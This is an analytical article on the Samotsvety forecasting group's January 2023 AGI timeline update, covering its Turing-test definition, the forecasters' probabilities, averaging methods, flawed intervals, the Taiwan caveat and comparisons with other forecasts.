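# The Samotsvety forecasters' January 2023 update to their AGI timelines

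## Who made the forecast, and what did they count as AGI?

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who put probabilities on world events, mostly as a hobby. On 24 January 2023, three members, Misha Yagudin, Jonathan Mann and Nuño Sempere, posted *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. A timeline here is a set of probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by given years, and AGI loosely means an AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. On average, eight forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of existing by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The post updated a similar forecast the group had published in September 2022, which another member, Eli Lifland, wrote up.

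### The group and its record

Samotsvety grew out of a team of three forecasters, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland. In 2020 they were competing on Foretell, a crowd forecasting site about technology and security run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) describes how they picked two questions each week, researched them separately, and spent about an hour on Sunday arguing over their differences. By then Foretell had scored more than 500 people on 20 questions, and Sempere ranked first. In January 2022, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme meant to support US government policy decisions.

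The three founders then invited others. Lifland's 2022 post on the Samotsvety site says they looked for very accurate forecasters who also left sensible comments, mostly on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with a few from INFER and Metaculus, which combines the public's forecasts. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections, and Lifland conceded that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. A few members were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. About five had some expertise in AI. Lifland gave his own, which was fairly modest, as an example. He had done some research on making models hard to fool in the last year of his undergraduate degree, then had a job applying AI to open-ended reasoning.

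Samotsvety's forecasting record is very good. *Team achievements*, the group's own account of its results, lists it first among teams on Foretell and INFER in both 2020 and 2021. The site's relative score compares a forecaster's errors with the crowd's, so a more negative number is better. In 2020 the team scored -0.912 and the runner-up -0.062. In 2021 it scored -3.259, against -0.889 for the runner-up and -0.267 for INFER's "Pro Forecasters". (An earlier version of *Team achievements* gives the 2021 scores as -2.43 and -1.039, a lead of 1.4 points over the runner-up rather than 2.4.) By September 2022, Samotsvety members held the top four places on INFER's overall leaderboard.

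The members' individual scores are also good. Twelve of the sixteen members with a profile on the page report a Brier score from Good Judgment Open, a measure of squared error on which zero is perfect, and all twelve beat the median. Mann beat it by the largest proportion, with 0.156 against 0.246. The founders picked people for their good scores, so some of this is due to selection. The group also discloses that its fourth place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, came from one large, correct bet that Russia would invade Ukraine, so that ranking means less than it seems to.

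It is harder to say whether Samotsvety is better than other elite forecasters. Lifland thought it was better than superforecasters, but admitted to bias and had to defend the claim in the discussion under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (Lifland, 2022), citing the INFER results and two poor superforecaster predictions, one of them about Covid cases. One commenter replied that anyone can find a few obvious misses by an elite group after the fact, and that a proper comparison would use questions chosen in advance. Another commenter, a superforecaster, was more favourable, saying that superforecasters do not always try very hard and that Samotsvety seemed close to an ideal group, though it was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment and had a cruder way of combining its members' forecasts.

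The group's track record doesn't bear very directly on AGI. Yagudin and colleagues warned that it came mostly from geopolitical and technological questions that would resolve within a year. Forecasters on such questions soon learn who was right and can adjust, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on a forecast for 2050, and how much of the skill carries over is an open question. One reader asked whether the group was also making one-year forecasts about AI, which outsiders could have checked. Yagudin answered that several "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models had been recorded privately and would not be made public.

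### The January meeting

Samotsvety updated its forecast after Epoch, a research organisation now named Epoch AI, asked for new numbers for a literature review it was compiling on timelines for transformative AI (TAI). TAI means AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, regardless of which tests it can pass. Epoch AI first published the review with the group's older forecast, then replaced that forecast with the new one.

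The group met on Saturday, 21 January 2023. Saturday meetings are its main activity, according to Dylan Matthews's profile for Vox, which (Roughly) Daily excerpted in *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it's about the future*. At the meeting Matthews watched, each member estimated the chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030, and the answers ranged from 8% to 24%.

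Eight people submitted AGI forecasts, which appear in the post under labels such as F1 instead of names. The post lists ten people who joined the discussion, submitted a forecast, or both: Aaron Ho, Sempere, Greg Justice, Pablo Stafforini, Vidur Kapur, Yagudin, Jared Leibowich, Tolga Bilge, Mann and Lifland. Presumably two of them gave no numbers. Readers can't tell which two, match a forecast to its author's track record, or give more weight to the members who know most about AI. Eight of the ten had also contributed in 2022. Alex Lyzhov, a doctoral student in machine learning who forecasts mainly on AI questions, contributed in 2022 but is not among the ten.

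Most of the forecasters had read Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though those short of time may have only skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. The 2022 post describes this reading in the same words, so it probably happened months before the January meeting.

Carlsmith also writes more about danger than dates. *How Not To Predict The Future*, a 2024 essay by Samotsvety member Hickman, summarises the method. Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six conditions, from the feasibility of powerful AI to an existential catastrophe, and multiplies them to reach a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Only the first condition is about timelines. Hickman put it at 80%, and got a 16.1% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six steps but 1.7% from a different breakdown devised by Mann. A careful forecaster's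 answers to the same question thus differed almost tenfold depending on how the problem was broken down. Dates may well be easier to forecast than AI risk, but this difference is a reason not to read much into the second digit of any of these numbers.

Yagudin and colleagues also worried that members who find AI important or interesting could have been more likely to turn up. They might well expect AGI sooner than those who stayed away, and the post has no figures from the absent members.

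### The definition

The Samotsvety forecasters date AGI's arrival to when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5% human" who can consult experts in various fields. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which.

In a footnote, the forecasters define a top-5% human as someone who would outscore 95% of the population on a mixture of general and more specific knowledge questions. This is a standard of knowledge, not of skill at a job. Access to experts raises it considerably, since a well-informed person who can consult a chemist or a lawyer is a much harder opponent than one working alone. The wording leaves unclear whether this person is a judge who questions the machine or a confederate the judges compare it with.

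"Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to identify the AI, and the human confederates try in good faith to show that they are human. This rules out easy versions in which the judges make small talk or the confederates act like robots for fun. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the confederates.

The group based its definition of AGI on question 11861 on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), though the two differ in substance as well as wording.

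| | Samotsvety, January 2023 | Metaculus question 11861 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | Not stated | At least two consecutive hours |
| People involved | A top-5% human with access to experts on various topics | Judges and confederates who all have expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails |
| Pass mark | At least half of judges rate the AI more human than at least a third of confederates | At least half of judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of confederates |
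| What sets the date | Development of a system capable of passing | Publication of a credible document reporting a pass |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Metaculus administrators |

Samotsvety's pass mark is stricter than Metaculus's. If there are five human confederates, Metaculus requires half of the judges to rank the AI above at least one of them, while Samotsvety requires half to rank it above at least two. If the AI imitated a human perfectly, each judge could only rank the six participants at random. A judge would then rank the AI above at least one human five times in six, and above at least two humans four times in six. Both figures are over one half, so a perfect imitation, or one slightly worse than perfect, would usually pass under either rule.

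Samotsvety's test conditions are looser, though. Two hours of questioning by a specialist who knows exactly where language models fail is a severe test, and Samotsvety's wording guarantees neither the two hours nor the specialist. Its "experts on various topics" may not include an AI researcher. The dates could also differ, because a system capable of passing might exist for years before anyone organised a proper test, and the Metaculus question would stay open until then.

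### The dispute over the test

The sharpest criticism of the definition came from Sempere, who had signed the post. On the day of the meeting, his essay *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023) argued that there may always be some way to identify an AI, and that this may hardly matter. The title refers to the test used in the film *Blade Runner* to tell androids from humans, who are otherwise almost indistinguishable. Image models might keep getting hands and teeth wrong. Language models might have catchphrases or a bland style, miss the latest news, fail to decode pictures made of text characters, or poorly understand things people seldom discuss, such as shame and intimate fears. A determined judge could use any of these flaws to identify the AI.

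But a customer who wants an illustration does not care whether a specialist could tell that AI made it. Sempere gave the example of a portrait photo altered with DALL-E 2, an image model of the time. Despite the model's known quirks, the photo was good enough for Sempere's social media profiles. Sempere wrote that an AI that passes the group's test "might take a really long time" to arrive, even if AI had a great economic impact well before that. If so, as the update briefly acknowledges, a forecast of when AI will pass the test gives dates that are too late for anyone who mainly wants to know when AI will change the world.

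A commenter on the update, aogara, agreed with Sempere and added that, conversely, an AI could pass the test and still have little economic effect, because regulation holds it back or because it costs more than the workers it would replace. It could also pass without being dangerous, if it has no goals of its own, is not misaligned, or cannot overpower humanity. aogara proposed forecasting something closer to what people care about: economic growth, existential risk itself, or the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. The energy measure would register a transformation even if AI took over and the human economy collapsed.

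Sempere rejected growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a replacement because GDP misses much of the value people get from things like Wikipedia. That objection seems right, but GDP has the advantage that statisticians publish it every year, whereas no one regularly publishes results from an adversarial Turing test.

Yagudin replied to aogara that the group had anticipated the problem. The organisers had told the forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" and not "as is", so that the numbers would not depend on edge cases. A week later aogara called this "fair enough" but doubted that the spirit of the definition referred to any single thing. Aogara wanted separate forecasts for separate abilities, because language, vision and robotics may reach human level at different times, and economic impact and existential risk may not coincide either.

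The instruction was probably the right one for getting sensible numbers from eight people in a meeting. Without it, some of them might have focused on whether a judge could catch an AI with a joke or a garbled picture. But it makes the forecast much harder to score. The post does not record what each forecaster took the spirit of the definition to be, so the average may combine dates for somewhat different events. If AI systems do most office work at the end of 2030, but a skilled interrogator can still unmask them within an hour, AGI will arguably have arrived in the spirit of the definition but not by its letter. The squared error on the 31% forecast would be about 0.10 if AGI were judged not to have arrived and 0.48 if it were judged to have arrived. Samotsvety named no one to make that ruling.

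## What probabilities did they give, and how were these combined?

Each of the eight forecasters answered in two formats. They gave the probability that AGI would exist by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and they gave the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Yagudin and colleagues published every answer, along with several ways of averaging them. (The labels skip F2, and the post doesn't explain why.)

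| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | Never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | Never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
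| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| **Mean** | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| **Standard deviation** | 7 points | 11 points | 9 points | 1 year | 9 years | 80 years |
| **Geometric mean** | 30% | 62% | 80% | 2026 | 2041 | 2163 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 30% | 63% | 82% | | | |

The forecasters agreed most closely on the year by which AGI had a 10% chance of arriving, which all eight put between 2025 and 2028. Their probabilities for AGI by 2030 varied more, from 20% to 40%, and the years by which they gave it a 50% chance varied more still, from 2034 to 2060.

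The mean 50% year is 2041, but six of the eight forecasters gave 2039 or earlier, and the median is 2038. The two latest answers, 2050 from F8 and 2060 from F9, raise the mean by more than four years, from about 2037.

Using both formats is a useful check, because people often contradict themselves when a question is rephrased. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers. Researchers asked for probabilities by fixed years predicted later dates than those asked for years at fixed probabilities. The Samotsvety averages don't show this problem. A straight line from 31% in 2030 to 63% in 2050 crosses 50% in about 2042, and the mean of the years the forecasters gave for a 50% probability is 2041.

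F1's answers are odd compared with the others. F1 gave a 10% probability of AGI by 2028 and 39% by 2030, a rise of 29 points in two years, but added only three points between 2050 and 2100.

### Does the choice of average matter?

The headline 31% is the simple mean of the eight probabilities for 2030, which add up to 244%. The exact mean is 30.5%, which the post rounds up.

The post also gives the geometric mean of odds, an average that many forecasters prefer. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. For 2030 the calculation goes like this:

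1. Turn each probability into odds. In the order of the table, this gives 0.639, 0.389, 0.351, 0.538, 0.667, 0.493, 0.250 and 0.299.
2. Multiply the eight odds together, which gives about 0.00115.
3. Take the eighth root, because there are eight forecasters. This gives 0.429.
4. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.429 / (1 + 0.429) = 0.30, or 30%.

The argument for using the geometric mean of odds, despite the extra work, is that a plain mean barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, so the plain mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the plain mean only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the second forecaster really knows something, but harmful if they are just overconfident.

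None of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave an extreme answer, so the choice of averaging method hardly matters. Before rounding, the plain mean and the geometric mean of odds are 30.5% and 30.0% for 2030, 62.5% and 63.0% for 2050, and 80.8% and 82.5% for 2100. The medians are close too, at 30.5%, 65% and 80%. Who came to the meeting probably mattered more, since one extra forecaster giving 5% for 2030 would have lowered the plain mean to 28% and the geometric mean of odds to 25%.

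The geometric means of the years in the table are less useful. They depend on where the calendar starts, and because years such as 2034 and 2060 differ by only about 1%, they are almost the same as the plain means. In a comment on the post by Yagudin and colleagues, EdoArad pointed out that it makes more sense to take the geometric mean of the number of years left until AGI, since a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Counting from 2022, that method gives a 50% year of 2040, close to the published figure, but it moves the 90% year from 2163 to 2143.

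### The "confidence intervals"

Yagudin and colleagues also published 50%, 80% and 95% intervals around each mean, labelled "CI". The 95% interval for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059. This range is for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. It does not mean that the forecasters were 95% confident AGI would arrive between 2024 and 2059.

According to a footnote, the 95% interval is just the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If forecasters' answers followed a bell curve, about 95% of them would fall in that range. So the interval describes how much eight people disagreed with each other. (It isn't a confidence interval for the group's average either. That would require dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight, which would narrow the 2030 interval from 16–45% to roughly 25–36%.)

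Each forecaster's uncertainty about the date was far larger than the disagreement among them. Even F5, who had the narrowest range of the eight, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2075, a span of fifty years. The published 80% interval for the year when the probability reaches 50% runs from 2030 to 2053, which is less than half as wide.

AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* repeats the mistake, giving the Samotsvety forecast as a 50% probability of AGI by 2041 "with a standard deviation of 9 years". Based on the forecasters' averages, the probability of AGI arriving between 2030 and 2050 is only about 32%. A reader who knows some statistics would infer from the standard deviation that it is about 68% for the slightly shorter period from 2032 to 2050.

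The bell curve also describes the disagreement poorly. The 95% interval for the 90% year runs from 2008 to 2320, so it starts 15 years before the forecasters met, although the earliest answer was 2075. The interval for the 50% year starts ten years before the earliest answer and still leaves out F9's 2060. The long tail of late answers widens the intervals, and because they are symmetrical, they extend just as far toward early dates, where there are no answers.

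Adamczewski's solution for the AI Impacts survey was to show the range containing the middle half of the responses, which doesn't require assuming a bell curve. The middle four Samotsvety forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2037, 2037, 2039 and 2039. The published 50% interval, from 2035 to 2047, makes these four look much more divided than they were.

### The forecasters who never reach 90%

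F1 and F6 gave no year by which AGI was 90% likely, because both thought the probability that it would ever exist was between 80% and 90%. They thought a catastrophe might permanently prevent it. F1 mentioned catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and called the estimate very uncertain. F6 mentioned existential risks other than AI misalignment, and added that more advanced AI could make these worse, for example if militaries used it in nuclear command and control.

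These two forecasters also gave the earliest years for a 50% chance of AGI, 2034 and 2035, and the highest probabilities of AGI by 2030. They expected AGI soon if it came at all, and their doubts that it would arrive by 2100 had little to do with the difficulty of building it. This may also explain why F1's probability hardly rises after 2050.

The mean 90% year of 2164 leaves both of them out, so it averages only six answers and is too early as a summary of the group. "Never" can't be averaged, but a median can include it by counting it as later than any date. The median 90% year is then 2225, about sixty years after the published mean. Neither figure is very reliable, because the six dated answers range from 2075 to 2250.

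### The Taiwan condition

In a footnote to the 2030 column, Samotsvety said that the forecast "depends significantly" on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan. Taiwan matters because it makes about 70% of the world's advanced computer chips, according to McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa*, which calls these chips arguably the key bottleneck to building the bigger computers that train more advanced AI. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 was "roughly 20% more likely" if there was no conflict between China and Taiwan, though it called this highly uncertain.

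"20% more likely" is ambiguous. If it means a fifth more likely, the probability of AGI by 2030 without trouble is 31% × 1.2, or about 37%. If it means 20 percentage points more, the probability is 51%.

Comparing the chance of trouble that the 51% and 37% readings each require helps to choose between them. The overall 31% must be a weighted average of the probabilities of AGI by 2030 with and without trouble. If trouble would make AGI by 2030 impossible, the 51% reading requires at least a 39% chance of trouble by then, since 1 − 31/51 = 0.39. If AGI still had a 10% chance despite the trouble, the required chance rises to 49%. The 37% reading requires only 17% in the first case and 23% in the second.

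Experts at the time took the risk seriously. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 64 China experts, of whom 52% thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of invasion within ten years. Only 8% thought the same of an invasion. Force short of invasion could mean a blockade or something much smaller, and the survey didn't define "likely" as a number, so it doesn't settle the matter.

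In November 2025, the Metaculus page for *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) listed a related question on which 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030. The 51% reading is therefore conceivable, but it requires the group to have thought that trouble was about 40% likely and that it would almost completely rule out AGI by 2030. The 37% reading needs neither assumption and is probably what the group meant.

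China had neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan by early December 2026. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), China massed more than 100 vessels in the region in early November. A Taiwanese official thought the scale suggested practice for a blockade, among other things. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts 294 Chinese military flights around the island that month, the most in any month of 2026, but still describes patrols and exercises. Each year without a blockade or an invasion moves the group's implied forecast for 2030 from 31% towards the higher figure that assumes no trouble.

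### Why two sets of Samotsvety numbers circulate

Two readers soon reworked the forecasts in the comments. EdoArad plotted all the answers together, leaving out the two missing 90% years, and noticed that they lay close to a logarithmic curve:

probability of AGI by year *y* = ½ log₁₀(*y* − 2022) − 0.15

On this curve, every doubling of the time since 2022 adds about 15 percentage points, so going from 8 years to 16 adds as much as going from 40 to 80. The formula can't be right at the extremes, as EdoArad acknowledged, because a probability must stay between 0 and 100% and the curve passes 100% in the 2220s. Within the range of the data, though, this two-number formula fits the 46 answers quite well.

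David Atkinson did the other re-analysis while updating Epoch AI's literature review of timelines. Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used to model waiting times, to each forecaster's answers. Two numbers set the curve's shape and scale. Each curve gives a probability for every year, including years the forecasters weren't asked about. Atkinson then combined the eight curves using the geometric mean of odds.

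| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published means | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| EdoArad's curve | 30% | 57% | 79% | 2025 | 2042 | 2148 |
| Atkinson's gamma fit | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

Atkinson called the results "pretty similar" to the originals, which is fair for 2030 and 2050 but not for the ends of the distribution. The fitted 10% year, 2024, is earlier than any of the eight forecasters gave. The refit also raises the probability of AGI by 2100 from 81% to 89% and puts the 90% year at 2104. Only F4 and F5 gave a probability that high or a 90% year that early.

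Most of that change must come from the curves, because applying the geometric mean of odds to the forecasters' actual answers gives just 82% for 2100. Adamczewski explains that a gamma distribution can match any two points a person gives, but usually not three. Samotsvety's forecasters gave up to six. In the AI Impacts survey, the worst fits missed at the 10% or 90% point and never at the 50% point. A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, which contradicts what F1 and F6 said outright. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves made little difference to the combined result of the AI Impacts survey, but that survey had far more respondents than Samotsvety's eight.

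Epoch AI uses the refitted numbers in its review, with 60% for 2050 instead of 59%. It explains in a note why they differ from Samotsvety's own, and warns that fitted curves will misrepresent people's beliefs in some important ways. Fitting curves made sense because Epoch AI was comparing forecasts that didn't all cover the same years. The published averages are the better source for what the eight forecasters believed, especially for 2100.

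Later publications cite both versions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the original 31%, 63% and 81%. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives about 28% by 2030 and infers from this a 25% chance by 2029. It also wrongly lists Samotsvety as using the same definition of AGI as an entry from Metaculus, a four-part test that includes robotic manipulation. Samotsvety's forecast was about an adversarial Turing test, which an AI could pass without a body.

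## How did the numbers differ from the group's 2022 forecast and from others of the time?

The January 2023 forecast was Samotsvety's second forecast of AGI timelines in under five months. Lifland ran the first in September 2022 by sending members a survey that included three questions from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Eleven people answered, and Samotsvety published the averages and ranges but not the individual answers.

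| | Average of all eleven | Range | Average of five with weaker ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

The five forecasters in the last column had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined Samotsvety. Lifland averaged their forecasts separately because readers might worry about in-group bias. They thought AGI less likely within 20 years but slightly more likely by 2100. His method dropped the highest and lowest answers, which would leave only three of the five, so these small differences don't mean much.

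### How big was the change?

Yagudin and colleagues described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100, where the average rose from 73% to 81%, but it understates the change for the 2022 forecast's 20-year period, which ran to late 2042. The January questions didn't include that date, but a straight line between the January averages for 2030 and 2050 gives roughly 50%. The probability therefore rose from about 32% to about 50%, and the odds roughly doubled, from 0.47 to 1.

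The change looks even larger in years. The forecasters gave no year for a 50% chance of AGI in 2022, but a straight line from their 32% in late 2042 to their 73% in 2100 reaches 50% in about 2068. A logarithmic curve, which rises faster at first, reaches it in about 2059. The January 2023 figure of 2041 is 18 to 27 years earlier than these estimates. Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter".

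### Were the two forecasts about the same thing?

The two forecasts defined AGI quite differently, and Yagudin and colleagues didn't mention this among their reasons for the new numbers. The 2022 forecast used the FTX Foundation's definition, given in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). That definition imagines a world in which, for any human who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. AGI has arrived once AI systems cause a transformation as profound as the one that would happen in such a world. AI needn't replace every job, and causing human extinction would count automatically. For the 2023 forecast, AI only had to be able to pass an adversarial Turing test.

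It isn't obvious which definition is harder to meet. Sempere thought that AI might greatly affect the economy long before it could pass the test. If so, the 2023 question was harder, and the forecasters changed their minds by more than 18 points. But aogara objected that regulation or high costs could keep an AI that passes the test from changing the economy much. In that case, the switch of definitions would have raised the numbers even if nobody had changed their mind.

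Some evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To qualify, an AI had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on almost exactly the FTX Foundation's definition. They evidently thought this economic definition was much harder to meet. The odds in their two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly seven, even though the second allows ten more years, whereas Samotsvety's odds only doubled.

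This comparison is imperfect because the survey had 78 superforecaster respondents, while at most 34 answered the tournament question, and only the tournament rewarded accuracy. Samotsvety's forecasters also had instructions to read their definition "in spirit", which may have brought it closer to the economic definition. Still, if they saw the two definitions even partly as the superforecasters did, the change of definition could explain much of the rise.

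The method of averaging also changed, but this had little effect on the results. In 2022 Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest answer, then took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. Applying the same method to the January 2023 answers gives 30% for 2030, 64% for 2050 and 82% for 2100, all within about a point of the published means. Restoring the answers he dropped in 2022, which are the two ends of each range, leaves the 20-year figure at 32% and lowers the 2100 figure from 73% to about 72%.

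### Did the forecasters change their minds, or did the group change?

Yagudin and colleagues described the two sets of forecasters as "very similar". Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov took part in 2022 but aren't in the 2023 acknowledgments, while Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur appear only in 2023. Two of the ten people acknowledged in 2023 presumably gave no numbers, so between six and eight of the January forecasters had also answered in September.

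In a group this small, a few departures could change the average a lot. The most sceptical January forecaster, F9, gave AGI about a 36% chance by late 2042, again estimated from a straight line between the published answers. So all eight were above the September average of 32%, yet in September at least one person had answered 10%. Both forecasts are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether that person didn't forecast in January or more than tripled their estimate.

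If Cambeiro, Hickman and Lyzhov had all answered 10% in September, the other eight would have averaged about 45%, and the change in who took part would explain most of the rise to 50%. That extreme case is unlikely, but a smaller effect of the same kind is plausible. The format also changed. Lifland collected the September answers by survey, while the January forecasters met to discuss the question, which may have moved the sceptics' estimates closer to the others'.

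### The group's reasons

Yagudin and colleagues gave several reasons for the change, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. One was that members had had more time to think, including about selection effects in the arguments they heard. People who find the case for early AGI unconvincing tend to move on to other subjects instead of writing rebuttals, so anyone who reads about the subject will mostly read arguments for early AGI. By itself this is a reason to expect AGI later, so presumably members decided that they had given this effect too much weight before, or that other considerations outweighed it.

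Members also relied less on the outside view (forecasting from base rates and past cases) and more on the inside view (forecasting from the details of how AI is progressing). Epoch AI thought this was a large factor in the change.

The simplest outside-view method the group mentioned is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed in all of *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed in the next one. AI research is usually dated from 1956, so by the end of 2022 there had been 67 years without AGI, and the chance for 2023 was 1/69. It shrinks slightly with each further failure. The chance of twenty more years without AGI is

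68/69 × 69/70 × … × 87/88 = 68/88 = 77%

which leaves a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2042.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation for 2036 and got 20%, but thought this was too high. Laplace's rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson's "semi-informative priors" instead base this first-year chance on comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After allowing for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, the central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

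Sempere, a Samotsvety member, was sympathetic to Laplace's rule. In the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Sempere noted that the founders of the field were very optimistic, expecting a significant advance from ten people in one summer. Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, since we know that AGI is a highly ambitious goal partly because decades of work haven't achieved it. Davidson conceded that this might have made the report's favoured range too low, but also pointed out that anyone who had started with some weight on Laplace's rule and some on more conservative rules would by now have almost no weight on Laplace's, because it implied that AGI would very likely have arrived decades ago.

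Yagudin and colleagues said that some members still gave such methods "substantial weight" in January, so a change in weights alone seems unlikely to have moved the average so far. The personal forecast of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, can stand in for the inside view. Her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 and 60% by 2050, or about 53% by late 2042. Mixing this with Laplace's 23% gives 32% if Laplace's rule has 70% of the weight, and 50% if it has only 10%. Members would have had to cut that weight drastically in four months, to a level that is hardly substantial.

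Members had begun to think more about how AI would progress year by year, and about the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Their thinking was probably still quite informal, since Yagudin commented on the day of the update that he hadn't yet written down his own year-by-year expectations in reasonable detail.

Members also had new evidence from spending a lot of time using state-of-the-art systems and seeing other people build new applications on them. In addition, Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter issue covering the update, *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, put the new investment at $10 billion. The update doesn't name ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, between the two forecasts, but it was very likely one of the systems members had been using.

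### Other forecasts of the time

The January forecast put AGI earlier than most others did, but close to the Metaculus forecast. The figures below for Metaculus, Cotra, Karnofsky and AI Impacts come from Epoch AI's literature review, and those for the superforecasters come from Hadshar.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 (8 people) | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
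| Metaculus, October 2022 (314 people) | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, August 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 (738 AI researchers) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 (27–32 people) | 1% | 21% | 75% | Not asked |

These forecasts use different definitions, and some of the numbers come from curves that Epoch AI fitted to incomplete answers. Such numbers can be very misleading. For example, Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036. Epoch AI left out that statement and fitted its curve only to his figures for 2060 and 2100, which gave a 24% chance by 2030.

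(F9's answers are almost the same as this version of Karnofsky's: 44% by 2050, 67% by 2100 and a 50% year of 2060. It could be a coincidence, or F9 may have deferred to Karnofsky, in which case Epoch AI partly counted him twice.)

The fairest comparison for the September forecast is with that of Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation's Future Fund and used the same definition in the same month. Beckstead and colleagues published his probabilities of 20% by January 2043 and 60% by 2100, both lower than Samotsvety's 32% and 73%. They offered $500,000 for an analysis that lowered the 20% to 10% or raised it to 45%, but FTX went bankrupt before they could pay anyone.

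The superforecasters' 1% was their probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, which is a different question from the one behind Samotsvety's 31%. Their forecast for "advanced AI" is closer in subject, since it required a Turing test, and its 90% interval of 2035 to 2120 implies only about a 5% chance by 2035. On the economic definition, they gave 13% by 2070, far below the 32% that Samotsvety had given for 2042. So the two groups disagreed, and the difference in wording explains only part of the gap.

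However, the superforecasters weren't very consistent. In the survey after the tournament, about 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. They had also made their tournament forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

### How much weight did Samotsvety deserve?

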